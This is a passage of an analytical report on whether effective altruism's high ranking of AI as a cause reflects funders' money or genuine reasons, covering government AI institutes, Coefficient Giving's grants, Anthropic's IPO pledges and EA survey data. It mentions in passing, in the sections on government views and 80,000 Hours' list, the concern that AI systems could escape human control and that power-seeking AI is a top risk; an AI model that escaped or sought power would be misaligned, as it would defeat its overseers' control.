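Its mission has changed as well. Gates and Szakal wanted the extra $17 million partly to speed up innovation and help American AI dominate foreign competitors, neither of which is AI safety by any normal definition. The rest of their plan covered testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats, studying advanced Chinese models and assessing the state of AI progress. Counting the whole $28 million as safety funding would therefore overstate the total.

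Politicians have also moved both institutes closer to the centre of government. Andy Burnham's new British government broke up the science department in July 2026 and moved the UK institute into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* quotes Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, who worried that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, or about three generations of frontier models. PBS News reports that officials in Washington recently asked staff at the US centre to report informally to a White House office (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) carries the same wire story). The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders can't use any strong evidence of danger it has found since then to check anyone's ranking.

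### Whether governments reached their own view

Governments answer to voters, have intelligence agencies that can assess threats independently, and don't need Open Philanthropy's money. If they concluded that advanced AI was dangerous, that would seem to be the outside opinion needed to support the reasons explanation.

In October 2023, Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of AI staff in Congress and several federal agencies. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had helped to start, which placed fellows in the offices of senators active on AI. Critics told him that the fellows drew attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms that AI was already causing. They also suspected that the rules favoured by people worried about catastrophe, such as licences for advanced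 models, would benefit the largest AI companies.

In December he reported that staff at RAND, a think tank that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. Laurie Clarke had already described similar links between effective altruists and Rishi Sunak's government in Britain.

Horizon and Open Philanthropy replied that they did not direct the fellows' work, and the offices that took fellows chose and supervised them. Outside money for congressional staff was also not new. Politico itself later found that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to pay for AI fellows through a scientific association's programme. These points answer the charge that Open Philanthropy was giving orders well, but they are weaker against the network explanation, which is that a programme that attracts people already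 worried about AI will supply offices with advisers who share that worry, without anyone giving orders.

The institutes' early appointments were similarly mixed. The British taskforce's advisory board in 2023 included the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. It also included Paul Christiano, Open Philanthropy's former technical adviser and Karnofsky's former housemate, who became head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024. The British institute has recruited over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A government would have had trouble finding experts on frontier AI without such connections, but Britain in 2023 still fails the test of an independent funder because people connected to Open Philanthropy were advising it.

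The US government since January 2025 comes closer to passing the test. The Trump administration owed nothing to the people in Politico's story and removed "safety" from the centre's name. It then asked Congress to more than double the centre's budget, and the House science committee unanimously approved Obernolte's bill. Coefficient Giving still works on policy in Washington and recently hired Caleb Watney to lead that work, but it is unlikely to be responsible for all of this.

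Officials and legislators with little sympathy for effective altruism have decided that the government should test powerful AI systems. Their decision is reasonably good evidence that AI can endanger security, but much weaker evidence that AI systems could escape human control, the concern that first led effective altruists to prioritize AI.

Voters' influence doesn't obviously favour that concern either. David Pocock, the Australian senator who complained about the small budget, said people were worried about jobs, democracy and society. The British package of October 2026 includes £10 million a year to study how AI will change work.

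### Acting on a risk without ranking it first

A government can fund an AI institute without ranking AI above other problems, because it funds thousands of things at once. The National Audit Office (2025) puts the British science department's budget at £16.4 billion. At £60–80 million a year, the AI Security Institute would receive less than 0.5% of that. The department underspent its 2024–25 estimate by £735.5 million, roughly ten times the institute's annual funding.

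Even within AI security, the institute isn't clearly the government's top priority. The same October package gives £165 million to a biosecurity initiative, most of it for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and £130 million to two cyber defence programmes. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the laboratory with up to £200 million in credits to use their models, so the government is also relying on the companies whose products its institute tests.

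The US budget request for 2027 is the nearest thing to a ranking. It would cut NIST's budget by more than a quarter, from $1,184 million to $854 million, excluding projects that individual members of Congress had added. It would also end a $175 million programme for small manufacturers but give the AI centre $17 million more. The administration clearly thinks the centre matters, since it would expand it despite these cuts. But the centre would still get only about 3% of NIST's money, and the House's version of the budget keeps the manufacturing programme.

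Governments also have different reasons for spending than effective altruists do. When the UK government launched the Alignment Project, it argued that solving alignment would keep Britain competitive and remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, lack of trust. A minister could accept this argument and still think catastrophe very unlikely. An effective altruist who ranks AI first is usually counting harm to everyone in the world, and often to future generations, which no finance ministry does. Small public budgets therefore neither disprove the ranking nor support it.

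### Geoffrey Irving's move to Resolution

Geoffrey Irving's career shows how people move between governments and the dominant funder's grantees. Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining the British institute, where he became chief scientist. In 2026 he left to lead Resolution, an alignment research organisation. Coefficient Giving gave Resolution $160 million, the funder's largest AI safety grant so far. Two other founders, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, came from the institute's alignment team, which had run the Alignment Project, and Resolution said more of their colleagues were joining. It merged this group with researchers from Timaeus, a smaller nonprofit, and hopes to have 40–80 staff within two years.

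Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution consists of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. The first part alone is about three times the Alignment Project's whole first round. Confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution says that Coefficient Giving will be its only funder at first, though it plans to look for other donors once it has results. Resolution has stayed outside the AI companies partly so that it can speak out if it finds that alignment is very hard, but it does not have the same independence from Coefficient Giving. It will also pass on a small part of the grant to other researchers, whom Coefficient Giving will therefore fund indirectly.

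In his interview with Smith, Berger said that government institutes have "had a hard time keeping and retaining staff", and that this left a lot of room for philanthropy. The US centre fits this description. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Obernolte also wanted to remove a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew that amendment too.

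Irving's account fits less well. In *Reflections on AISI* he called the institute his favourite job so far and gave family reasons for moving back to California. He thought friction with the rest of government had mostly eased, and he planned to stay on as an adviser. But he had come to believe that independent groups could do far more useful research than he had assumed when he worked at an AI company. None of this explains why his colleagues left with him. Resolution pays well above what nonprofits and universities normally offer, which may have helped persuade them. If so, Coefficient Giving's money contributed to the problem Berger described.

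Berger expects people to move in the other direction as well. He told Smith that regulators could later hire the kind of experts philanthropy supports now. If they do, governments will know more about AI, but more of their advisers will have built their careers on Coefficient Giving's grants. A government's agreement with the funder will then be weaker evidence that the funder was right.

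## Donors whose wealth comes from AI companies

Shareholders in Anthropic and OpenAI have promised or set aside roughly $400 billion for charity, but very little of it had reached recipients by early December 2026. Many of Anthropic's staff can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Spending from this money therefore can't explain AI's high rank so far, although people's expectations of it may have had some effect.

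A lab-equity donor is a person or organization whose giving comes from shares in a company that builds frontier AI. Newly rich staff at these companies are the obvious examples, but Tallinn, Moskovitz and others who already funded AI safety also invested early in Anthropic, so their money may be less separate from the staff's than it looks.

### Anthropic's three channels

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Its money can reach charities through a company fund, its employees and its co-founders.

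Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The board may add another 2% each time Anthropic's value rises by half above a baseline. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) puts the fund's holding at 846.8 million shares, or about $70 billion at the offer price. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, not a charity. Anthropic chose this form so that it could switch between donating to nonprofits and paying particular groups of people directly. Anthropic therefore still controls the shares, and it has not announced when the fund will start paying out.

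About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a scheme in which they pledge shares to charity and the company adds more. Longer-serving employees get three matching shares for each one they pledge, and newer employees get one. Canelakes cites TechCrunch's estimate that, at $95 a share, staff had pledged about $23 billion, which would draw roughly $53 billion in matches. The average match is therefore 2.3 to one, so longer-serving employees must have made about two-thirds of the pledges by value. If the matching shares go wherever the employee's own shares go, these employees will direct nearly four-fifths of the combined $76 billion. They are probably closer to effective altruism than recent hires.

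Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged 80% of their equity. According to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), they own about 1.69 billion shares between them, so their pledges were worth $112 billion at the offer price. In January, Fortune (2026) reported an estimate of $3.7 billion for each founder, which put the pledges at about $21 billion. The total rose because Anthropic became much more valuable, not because anyone pledged a larger percentage. In its share-sale filing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so a founder could legally back out.

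The table restates all of this at the offer price.

| Channel | Value at $83 a share | Status in early December 2026 | When it can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $70B | Set aside, in a company that Anthropic owns | No timetable |
| Employees' shares | $20B | Pledged | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Company match | $46B | Promised on top of employees' gifts | As employees give |
| Co-founders' shares | $112B | Pledged, but not binding | Some from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

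The total is $248 billion, of which Anthropic has set aside only the first $70 billion. The total changes by about $30 billion for every $10 change in the share price, which swung by more than $30 in the first three days of trading.

The delay comes mainly from lock-ups, which stop insiders from selling their shares for a while after a company goes public. Their main purpose is to keep a flood of sales from lowering the share price. Anthropic's lock-up lasts up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 days for the co-founders, though some of the co-founders' shares may be released about halfway through. Lock-ups don't always prevent gifts, but *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring.

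Charities may have to wait even longer because Anthropic works with companies that offer donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a sponsoring charity. A donor who puts shares into one gets the tax deduction immediately and can't take the gift back, but doesn't have to pass the money on by any particular date. Shares in such an account are more firmly committed than the co-founders' pledges, but they don't fund work such as malaria net distribution or AI research until the money leaves the account.

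Anthropic counts some of its charitable promises as a cost. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company showed prospective investors a non-cash expense linked to charitable giving.

Far less money has gone out so far. In 2026, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that promotes AI safeguards, on condition that none of it went towards influencing elections (Anthropic, 2026). That is about 2% of what the main AI safety funders together expected to give that year. Anthropic has also promised $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. The first $500,000 of the Bay Area money went to a food bank, a homeless shelter, a firefighters' toy programme and another local charity.

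### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is further along because it already owns its assets and doesn't have to wait for pledges. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that it had $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares at the end of 2025. During that year it gave about $41 million, or about 0.025% of those holdings, to more than 200 organisations, which averages roughly $200,000 each.

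This comparison is a little unfair because OpenAI only finished restructuring in October 2025 and a large stake in a private company is hard to spend. The foundation gave much more in 2026, but the nearly $200 million it had reportedly paid out by late September was about 0.1% of its assets at the start of the year.

The OpenAI Foundation says its AI resilience programme supports technical solutions that maximise AI's benefits and minimise its risks. Its other announcements in September 2026 included public health data and AI forecasts for small farmers.

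The foundation doesn't meet the test for an independent funder. Open Philanthropy funded it in 2017 under its earlier name, Trefethen left Coefficient Giving to work there, and Christiano joined its board in September 2026. However, its money comes from a separate source, so its wealth doesn't depend on Coefficient Giving.

### What the money could change before it arrives

80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* recommends grantmaking as a career partly because the field may soon have far more money to give away. The organization's best guess is that philanthropists had spent less than $5 billion on AI safety in total by mid-2026, and it thinks the field could soon get $5 billion a year. The second figure relies on Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated in May that leading American AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy.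 AI safety would need to attract about 14% of that to reach $5 billion.

Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Berger's similar figure, about $40 billion a year, comes from a model that assumes both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Only Anthropic had done so by late November. Pollard also quotes the historian Benjamin Soskis, who thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe" but expects AI donors to feel more urgency.

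This anticipation could raise AI's rank. A student choosing a career might reasonably prefer a field that is about to get billions of dollars, and a charity might add some AI work to try to attract a donor from Anthropic. But the expected billions make AI safety look less neglected, which should lower its rank. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

The best-documented effect so far is on global health. When Coefficient Giving announced its $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations, it said it expected "considerably more future funding for this kind of work", so it could spend faster now because others would probably pay later. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months preparing to grow. Its recipients need mobile phones to get the transfers, so it raised investment to build a supply chain for phones that cost about $15 each.

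The 2024 EA Survey took place about two years before Anthropic's share sale. Some respondents may already have been thinking about Anthropic's future donors, but this is unlikely to explain much of AI's position in that survey.

### Several funders, one source of wealth

Some AI company shareholders were funding AI safety long before the share sale. In May 2021, Anthropic announced its first large funding round, a $124 million round led by Tallinn (Anthropic, 2021). The other investors included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and Macroscopic, which then had a different name. Tallinn and Macroscopic invested again in Anthropic's next round, which Sam Bankman-Fried led.

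The funders with a link to the 2021 round are Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), Macroscopic, Schmidt Sciences and Lightcone Commons. Together they account for about two-thirds of the private AI safety funding expected in 2026. Including the OpenAI Foundation raises the share to about four-fifths. By this measure, the field has diversified much less than one would expect from the number of funders.

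Tallinn, Moskovitz and Schmidt do not necessarily depend financially on Anthropic. All three were rich before they invested, and Anthropic did not announce how much each put in. A spokesperson for Moskovitz and Tuna told The New York Times that the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. They have not named the nonprofit. If it makes grants, its budget will still rise and fall with the value of Anthropic's shares.

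An early investor's exposure can also grow without new investment. Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion before the funding talks of January 2026 to about $1.5 trillion in November. Anyone who kept their shares probably has a much larger part of their wealth in AI than a year earlier.

Chen asked roughly five people with relevant knowledge how likely it was that Anthropic, OpenAI and similar companies would lose about 80% of their valuation or revenue within two years. One thought the chance was "not that low" and said Claude had estimated 10%, which seemed too low to them. These are guesses, but even a 10% chance matters to an organisation about to double its staff.

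An 80% fall from the offer price would cut the co-founders' pledge to about $22 billion, roughly where it was in January, and the Public Benefit Fund to $14 billion. Both would still be very large next to the field's annual budget, so a crash would not necessarily leave AI safety without rich supporters. The immediate danger would be to existing grantees. A group funded equally by Coefficient Giving, SFF and Macroscopic is well protected if one of them changes its mind, but much less so if all three lose wealth in the same month. The collapse of FTX showed how quickly one donor's wealth can disappear.

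Stan worries that outside scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. Her example is Redwood Research, which helped analyse the Hugging Face breach and relies largely on funding from Coefficient Giving. The worry is mostly about the future, since Coefficient Giving was funding Redwood well before Anthropic's employees could sell any shares. It would become more pressing if those employees took over much of the funding.

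One of Chen's respondents suggested that a crash might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be less useful in a world where AI companies had collapsed. If they collapsed because progress had stalled, there would presumably be more time to prepare for the danger. But Chen also mentioned that a government might shut down Anthropic in favour of a rival, in which case donors would lose money while the technology kept advancing.

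The allegation is also hard to test because rapid AI progress both strengthens the evidence for taking AI risk seriously and makes the people who fund AI safety richer. We would therefore expect AI to stay near the top whether its rank depends on the money or on the evidence. A crash in share prices while AI kept improving would be more informative, because donors would have less money but the evidence would be no weaker.

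### What these donors say they will fund

Under Anthropic's stated plans, the Public Benefit Fund may pay for fairly little AI safety work, even though it is the largest pool of shares that anyone at the company has set aside. The company's main example of what the fund would support is help for workers harmed by AI. Anthropic intends to keep most of its safety and interpretability research in-house, because that work has commercial value as well as public benefit.

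The co-founders have not named their recipients. In the January essay that set out the pledge, Dario Amodei worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", which suggests an interest in inequality at least as much as in AI safety. The US Treasury secretary has said that at least one co-founder will give to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children.

Employees seem more likely to support effective altruism's usual causes. *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) cites reports that some plan to give to organisations in the movement, which could mean health, animals or AI. The philosopher Peter Singer sees a chance to make a real impact on extreme poverty. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animal welfare, has talked to a couple of Anthropic employees and expects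 "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy. Singer and Shorb both want these donors to support particular causes, so their hopes are weak evidence of what the donors will do.

The amounts are so large that AI safety could receive a lot of money without being any donor's top cause. If 2% of the $248 billion went to it, that would match 80,000 Hours' upper guess for everything philanthropists had ever spent on AI safety. A group of donors could give most of their money to global health and still become the largest funders of AI safety, so their dollar totals would be a poor guide to how highly they ranked it.

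Coefficient Giving would probably help direct some of the money. Its staff wrote in the forum post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they were advising dozens of AI safety funders besides Good Ventures, some of whom could give billions. At a public discussion in July, Berger said he did not expect the organisation to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role", because there was plenty of room for others. Coefficient Giving could help direct billions without dominating the field if total funding grows fast enough.

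### Whether the cause flatters the employer

Anthropic employees have an obvious reason to like the idea that, if AI might destroy civilisation, the people building it carefully have perhaps the most important job in the world. Shultz is scathing about this mindset, which he thinks lets technology executives excuse their own hubris and selfishness. He quotes CNN's summary of the reasoning, that if catastrophe is possible, the "good guys" should control the technology.

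The main reply is that many of these donors were worried about AI risk before they owned shares in AI companies, so the shares can't have caused their early concern. Tallinn had been worried since about 2009. Good Ventures made its first AI grant in 2015, six years before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic. Members of Anthropic's founding team worked on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early research agenda for the field, before they started the company.

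Amodei's history, much of which Shultz recounts to criticise him, mostly supports the reply. He became involved with GiveWell in 2008, and in 2010 he wrote a guest post for its blog about whether to give $10,000 to a group fighting tuberculosis in adults or to one vaccinating African children. Evidently he took careful giving seriously long before he was rich. But both options were in global health, and by 2017 he was an AI researcher at OpenAI and was advising Open Philanthropy on AI. A sceptic could say that his priorities changed with his career, even if his shares did not influence them.

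The reply also applies to only a few people. Anthropic had around 40 staff when it announced its second funding round in 2022 and about 5,300 by the time it went public, so more than 99% of those 5,300 joined after the announcement. Some surely took the job because they already worried about AI. Others may have started worrying after they joined, when their colleagues and their pay gave them reasons to.

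AI wealth can also move a ranking of causes by dollars without changing anyone's beliefs, an effect that the argument about who believed what first leaves out. Suppose two effective altruists start with equal savings. One thinks AI is the most important problem and joins Anthropic, and the other thinks malaria is and joins a health charity. Ten years later the first has perhaps a thousand times as much to donate. The ranking by dollars has moved towards AI, although neither person has changed their mind or been insincere, and a survey that counts each of them once would show no change. This seems a stronger version of the charge than the claim that donors are fooling themselves, and it applies to Moskovitz and Tallinn as well as to employees.

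Giving shares away doesn't end a founder's attachment to the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a body owned by its co-founders gets 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, although a separate trust can appoint most of the board. Sataua calculates that a founder could donate 98% of their shares and still help decide how that body votes. Such a donor would have little money left in Anthropic but still have a lot of power over it and pride in it, and might hesitate to fund its critics.

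Grants that could cost the donor money would be the most useful evidence about motives. Tallinn has the best record of making them, since he supports speed limits and off-switches for AI, which could easily reduce the value of an AI company's shares. Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action are harder to interpret because safeguards would constrain Anthropic but might constrain less cautious rivals more. Anthropic's employees have had little chance to fund such grants with their own shares because most are still locked up.

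## Whether AI kept its top rank

AI has stayed at or near the top of effective altruists' rankings since 2022, but whether it comes first depends on who is doing the ranking. Members of the movement rated it equal to global health in 2024. People who run the movement's organisations wanted it to get the largest share of resources in 2023 and 2024, though by a smaller margin in 2024. The best-known career advisers have ranked it first since 2016 and now research little else. Coefficient Giving expects to commit about as much to global health as to AI in 2026.

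The best data on members come from 2024 and therefore predate most of the growth in funding.

### How members rate AI

The EA Survey's five-point scale lets respondents rate several causes as the top priority, so the ratings measure how strongly they support each cause without making them choose between causes such as AI and malaria.

About 3,000 people took the survey in November and December 2022. It makes a convenient baseline because FTX collapsed and OpenAI released ChatGPT at around the same time. Elsey and Moss report in *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization* that global poverty and AI risk got the highest average ratings, with biosecurity close behind. They also compared causes within each person's answers. For example, AI scored 1 against global poverty if the person rated AI higher, 0 if they rated it lower, and 0.5 if they rated the two equally. The averages for AI, global poverty and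 biosecurity were all around 0.5, so none had a real lead.

Elsey and Moss also grouped respondents by which causes they rated highest. About 38% gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes, 21% only to near-term causes that help people, and 26% to both. The longtermist group had more chances to include someone's favourite because it contained five of the survey's causes, while the near-term group contained three, so these figures are weaker evidence of a preference for AI than they seem.

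AI did worse when people had to divide a fixed budget. About 600 people answered a supplementary survey between December 2023 and January 2024, a year after ChatGPT's release. On average they gave 29.7% of the movement's resources to global health and 23.2% to AI. Elsey and Moss estimate that roughly half gave global health their largest or joint largest share, compared with 37% for AI.

AI's average rating rose between 2022 and 2024. In 2024 it tied with global health, though slightly more people called AI the top priority. The 2024 survey's budget question covered only broad groups of causes, so it can't show whether AI's share had grown from 23.2%.

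AI's rise started long before 2022. Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that global health dominated the early surveys, which began in 2015, and that AI's rating has climbed steadily since. But Open Philanthropy's AI grants grew and AI systems became more capable over the same decade, so the trend fits both the money explanation and the reasons explanation.

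The recent rise might also come from a change in who answers. The 2024 survey had nearly 40% fewer responses than the 2022 survey. If people who cared less about AI left the movement after FTX collapsed, or stopped filling in surveys, AI's average would go up without anyone changing their mind.

Some evidence counts against this. People who agree with longtermism, or who are comfortable with unlikely but very large payoffs, tend to rate AI higher. If the survey had lost mainly people who reject these ideas, average agreement with the ideas should have risen. It hardly changed between 2022 and 2024, and agreement with longtermism fell slightly. People seem to have become more worried about AI without becoming more longtermist, roughly as one would expect if they were reacting to ChatGPT and its successors.

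Rethink Priorities was still publicising the 2024 results in February 2026, and a reader of Ballan's summary asked why there had been no survey in 2025. There don't seem to be any 2026 results either. This gap is serious because Coefficient Giving's share of private AI safety funding is probably only now starting to fall, and the 2024 ratings can't show whether AI keeps its top rank as that happens.

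### Why committed members rate AI higher

AI has a clearer lead among people who describe themselves as highly engaged in effective altruism. In 2022, these respondents gave AI their highest average rating and also rated biosecurity above global poverty. Among them, 47% gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes and 13% only to near-term ones, compared with 26% and 31% of less engaged respondents.

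The gap between highly engaged and less engaged respondents remained in 2024. Highly engaged respondents allocated 38.9% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term causes that help people, while less engaged respondents allocated 29.7% and 45.8%. Engagement predicted people's priorities much better than age, gender or being a student did.

Someone who believes the money explanation would expect this. Highly engaged people are more likely to work for an organisation that Coefficient Giving funds, to hope for a grant, or to have friends who depend on one. They also hear more about AI at the movement's conferences, which Coefficient Giving largely pays for. People who disagree with its priorities have less reason to stay and become highly engaged.

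Someone who believes the reasons explanation would expect it too. The argument for AI safety is longer and stranger than the argument for malaria nets, so people who have spent years reading about and debating AI safety should be more likely to accept it.

At least part of the gap probably comes from people changing their minds. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* reports that 42% of respondents had changed cause since joining the movement. Of those, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% had moved towards reducing catastrophic risks or otherwise improving the long-term future. But the survey can't distinguish between people who changed their minds because of a good argument, a job offer or a new group of friends.

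Highly engaged respondents also rated animal welfare higher and global health lower than others did, although Open Philanthropy funded both, so they don't simply favour whatever the funder pays for. A defender of the money explanation could reply that most global health money goes to charities outside the movement for goods such as nets and vaccines, while much of the AI money pays the salaries of people inside it.

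A useful comparison would be between highly engaged people whose salaries depend on Coefficient Giving and equally engaged people whose salaries don't, but the published results group people by engagement, not by who pays them.

The gap will also make the next survey harder to interpret. *Building sustainable momentum*, the Centre for Effective Altruism's report on 2025, says participation in the centre's programmes grew by 20–25% that year. If many less engaged newcomers answer the next survey, AI's average rating could fall even if no one who took the 2024 survey has changed their mind.

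### What the movement's leaders want

The Meta Coordination Forum is an invitation-only meeting for people who run or fund organisations that build the effective altruism community. Before the 2023 meeting, 41 of the 45 invitees answered a survey, most of them in early August. The 38 who said how they would divide the movement's resources gave an average of 47% to reducing existential risk from AI. Helping people in the near term got 14%, and animals and pandemics got 12% each.

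Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 attendees of the 2024 meeting. The attendees gave AI 26.8%, global health 15.7% and farm animal welfare 14.7%. AI still ranked first, but its share was 1.7 times that of global health, whereas in 2023 it had been 3.4 times that of near-term help for people.

Much of this drop may not be real. The 2024 survey had a longer list of causes, including community building, which took 10.2%. The organisers also picked the 2024 attendees with a focus on branding and funding decisions. Individual answers for AI ranged from about 5% to 45%, so replacing a few attendees could have changed the average considerably.

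The longer list can't explain everything, though. When the surveys' causes are grouped broadly, existential risk and other work on the long-term future got 74% in 2023, while the nearest category in 2024 got 45%. Attendees' average agreement that the movement should promote AI safety more than its other ideas was also over a point lower in 2024, on a seven-point scale.

Either the leaders had come to favour AI as a cause a little less, or the organisers had invited people who already favoured it less. The 2023 survey also came less than a year after ChatGPT's release, when AI was an unusually exciting topic. AI's share in 2024 was similar to its share in a 2019 survey of leaders, so 2023 may have been the exception.

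The 2023 invitees also rated how much their organisation's priorities ended up deferring to Open Philanthropy, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (totally). The average was 4.4, compared with 2.1 for deference to the Centre for Effective Altruism. This is some of the most direct evidence for the money explanation, since it comes from people who make decisions at these organisations. Some invitees worked for Open Philanthropy, which may have raised the average. An organisation might also defer because it trusts Open Philanthropy's research, and the ratings don't distinguish that from financial need.

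This deference is also a little awkward because, in the 2024 EA Survey, people who prioritised AI were less likely than others to think that the movement should defer to mainstream experts. They may be unusually independent thinkers, but people can reject outside experts and still rely heavily on a funder whose staff they know.

In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, which began as a memo for the 2025 forum, MacAskill (2025) wrote that some people wanted to refocus the movement on global health and animal welfare. He argued that it should take on the whole transition to a society with AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), including neglected subjects such as the welfare and character of AI systems. His proposal would keep AI at the centre while moving some attention away from traditional AI safety.

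### Career advice and conferences

80,000 Hours has ranked AI first for about as long as Open Philanthropy has treated it as a major priority. Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* describes the 2016 ranking, in which 80,000 Hours rated AI risk over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, the lowest-rated area. That figure depended on the organisation's baseline assumptions, which readers could change by taking a quiz.

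The founders started with global poverty in 2009. They then moved on to factory farming, future generations and existential risks, each time looking for a bigger or more neglected problem, according to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*. This fits the explanation based on reasons fairly well, although the founders knew Bostrom's colleagues in Oxford and credit them with introducing the arguments about future generations.

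In April 2025, 80,000 Hours went further and decided to concentrate on AGI. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80,000 Hours, 2025) gives three reasons: AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, there was still time to influence it before laws and norms were settled, and the organisation lacked the staff to cover AI safety well alongside everything else. The organisation planned to do little or no research on careers in causes unrelated to AI. It recognised that this would make those causes more neglected and hoped other groups would fill the gap.

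In January 2026 the organisation replaced "AGI by 2030" on that page with "AGI within the next decade", because it now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030. AI's rank didn't change. The danger would be about as large if AGI arrived a few years later, but people would have more time to work on other things first.

The AI problems on the list have changed more than AI's position. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) added the risk of a small group using AI to seize power. Small Wars Journal (2026) reprinted a list in January that ranks power-seeking AI systems first, extreme concentration of power second and engineered pandemics third. 80,000 Hours' own list from early 2026 places global health near the bottom, just above climate change, though the organisation still considers global health far more pressing than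 most problems people normally work on.

Splitting AI into several problems makes it easier for AI to stay on top as funding grows. 80,000 Hours would lower a problem's rank if enough people worked on it. It estimates that around 1,000 people work on keeping AI systems aligned with human interests and under control, but only a handful work on preventing AI-enabled seizures of power. It thinks the second problem might be the better choice for some people because so few work on it. This applies the neglectedness criterion consistently, but it means a newer AI problem can take the top spot when an older one gets crowded.

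Since April 2025, the ranking has also become weaker evidence that AI deserves its place. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that its views on unrelated problems probably won't stay current because it no longer investigates them. It could still lower AI's rank if progress stalled, but it is unlikely to discover that malaria or factory farming has become more urgent. It also names Coefficient Giving, a funder, among the main sources of research and advice behind the list, so agreement between the two is not an independent check.

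The organisation sets out which beliefs most affect its ranking. If it stopped caring about future generations and animals but still expected transformative AGI by 2030, AI would plausibly remain among its top problems because of the danger to people alive today. If it also gave up its expectations about AGI and its focus on catastrophic risks, global health might come first. So an argument showing that AGI is far away or fairly safe should be able to lower AI's rank.

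The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences and online forum, officially doesn't rank causes. Soon after becoming its chief executive, Robinson (2024) insisted in *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA* that "EA is not AI safety". He said the centre would promote ways of thinking about how to do good and leave people to choose their own causes.

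In practice AI got the most attention, and Robinson expected that to continue. A third of the main-stage sessions at the centre's 2023 conferences covered subjects that cut across causes. Of the rest, 64% were about existential risk, 21% about global health and 15% about animal welfare.

Robinson said that most of the centre's funding came from an Open Philanthropy team that worked mainly on risks from emerging technologies, and that he thought it would be wrong to spend that team's money on a conference purely about animal welfare. He also had to make progress on measures that funders cared about to get more funding. In 2024 the centre devoted one of its conferences to global catastrophic risks, partly because of its funder's priorities.

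Robinson listed money as one influence on the centre's priorities, along with the views of its staff and of people who had thought a lot about comparing causes. Both groups favoured existential risk. A commenter on Robinson's post replied that these influences aren't separate, since what the centre can get funding for affects who wants to work there and which experts they trust.

Robinson had a similar worry about the leader surveys. If people use the results to justify focusing on existential risk, the organisers may invite more people who work on it, and the next survey will then show even more support for it.

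He used to regard AI safety as a delusion of privileged technology workers, and a friend tried for years to interest him in it without success. He changed his mind after he joined Open Philanthropy and spent many hours talking with people who shared his values but ranked causes differently. It is hard to tell whether he finally gave good arguments a fair hearing or gradually adopted his colleagues' views.

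Robinson also rejected the idea that the centre should copy members' priorities from surveys, because members haven't all thought equally hard about causes. Members could therefore lose interest in AI without much immediate effect on what the centre features. The centre still calls itself principles-first in 2026, and one of its stated goals is to make the movement less dependent on a single funder.

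### How Coefficient Giving divides its money

AI no longer has a clear lead in dollars at Coefficient Giving. The July commitment to GiveWell's recommendations, described in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), roughly matches what the organisation expects to commit to AI in 2026. Under its earlier plan, AI would have received nearly six times as much as GiveWell's recommendations.

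The AI total leaves out more than $150 million for biosecurity, some of which funds protection against AI-assisted weapons, and the GiveWell total leaves out Coefficient Giving's other global health work, which is also growing. Global health may therefore end up slightly ahead of AI in 2026.

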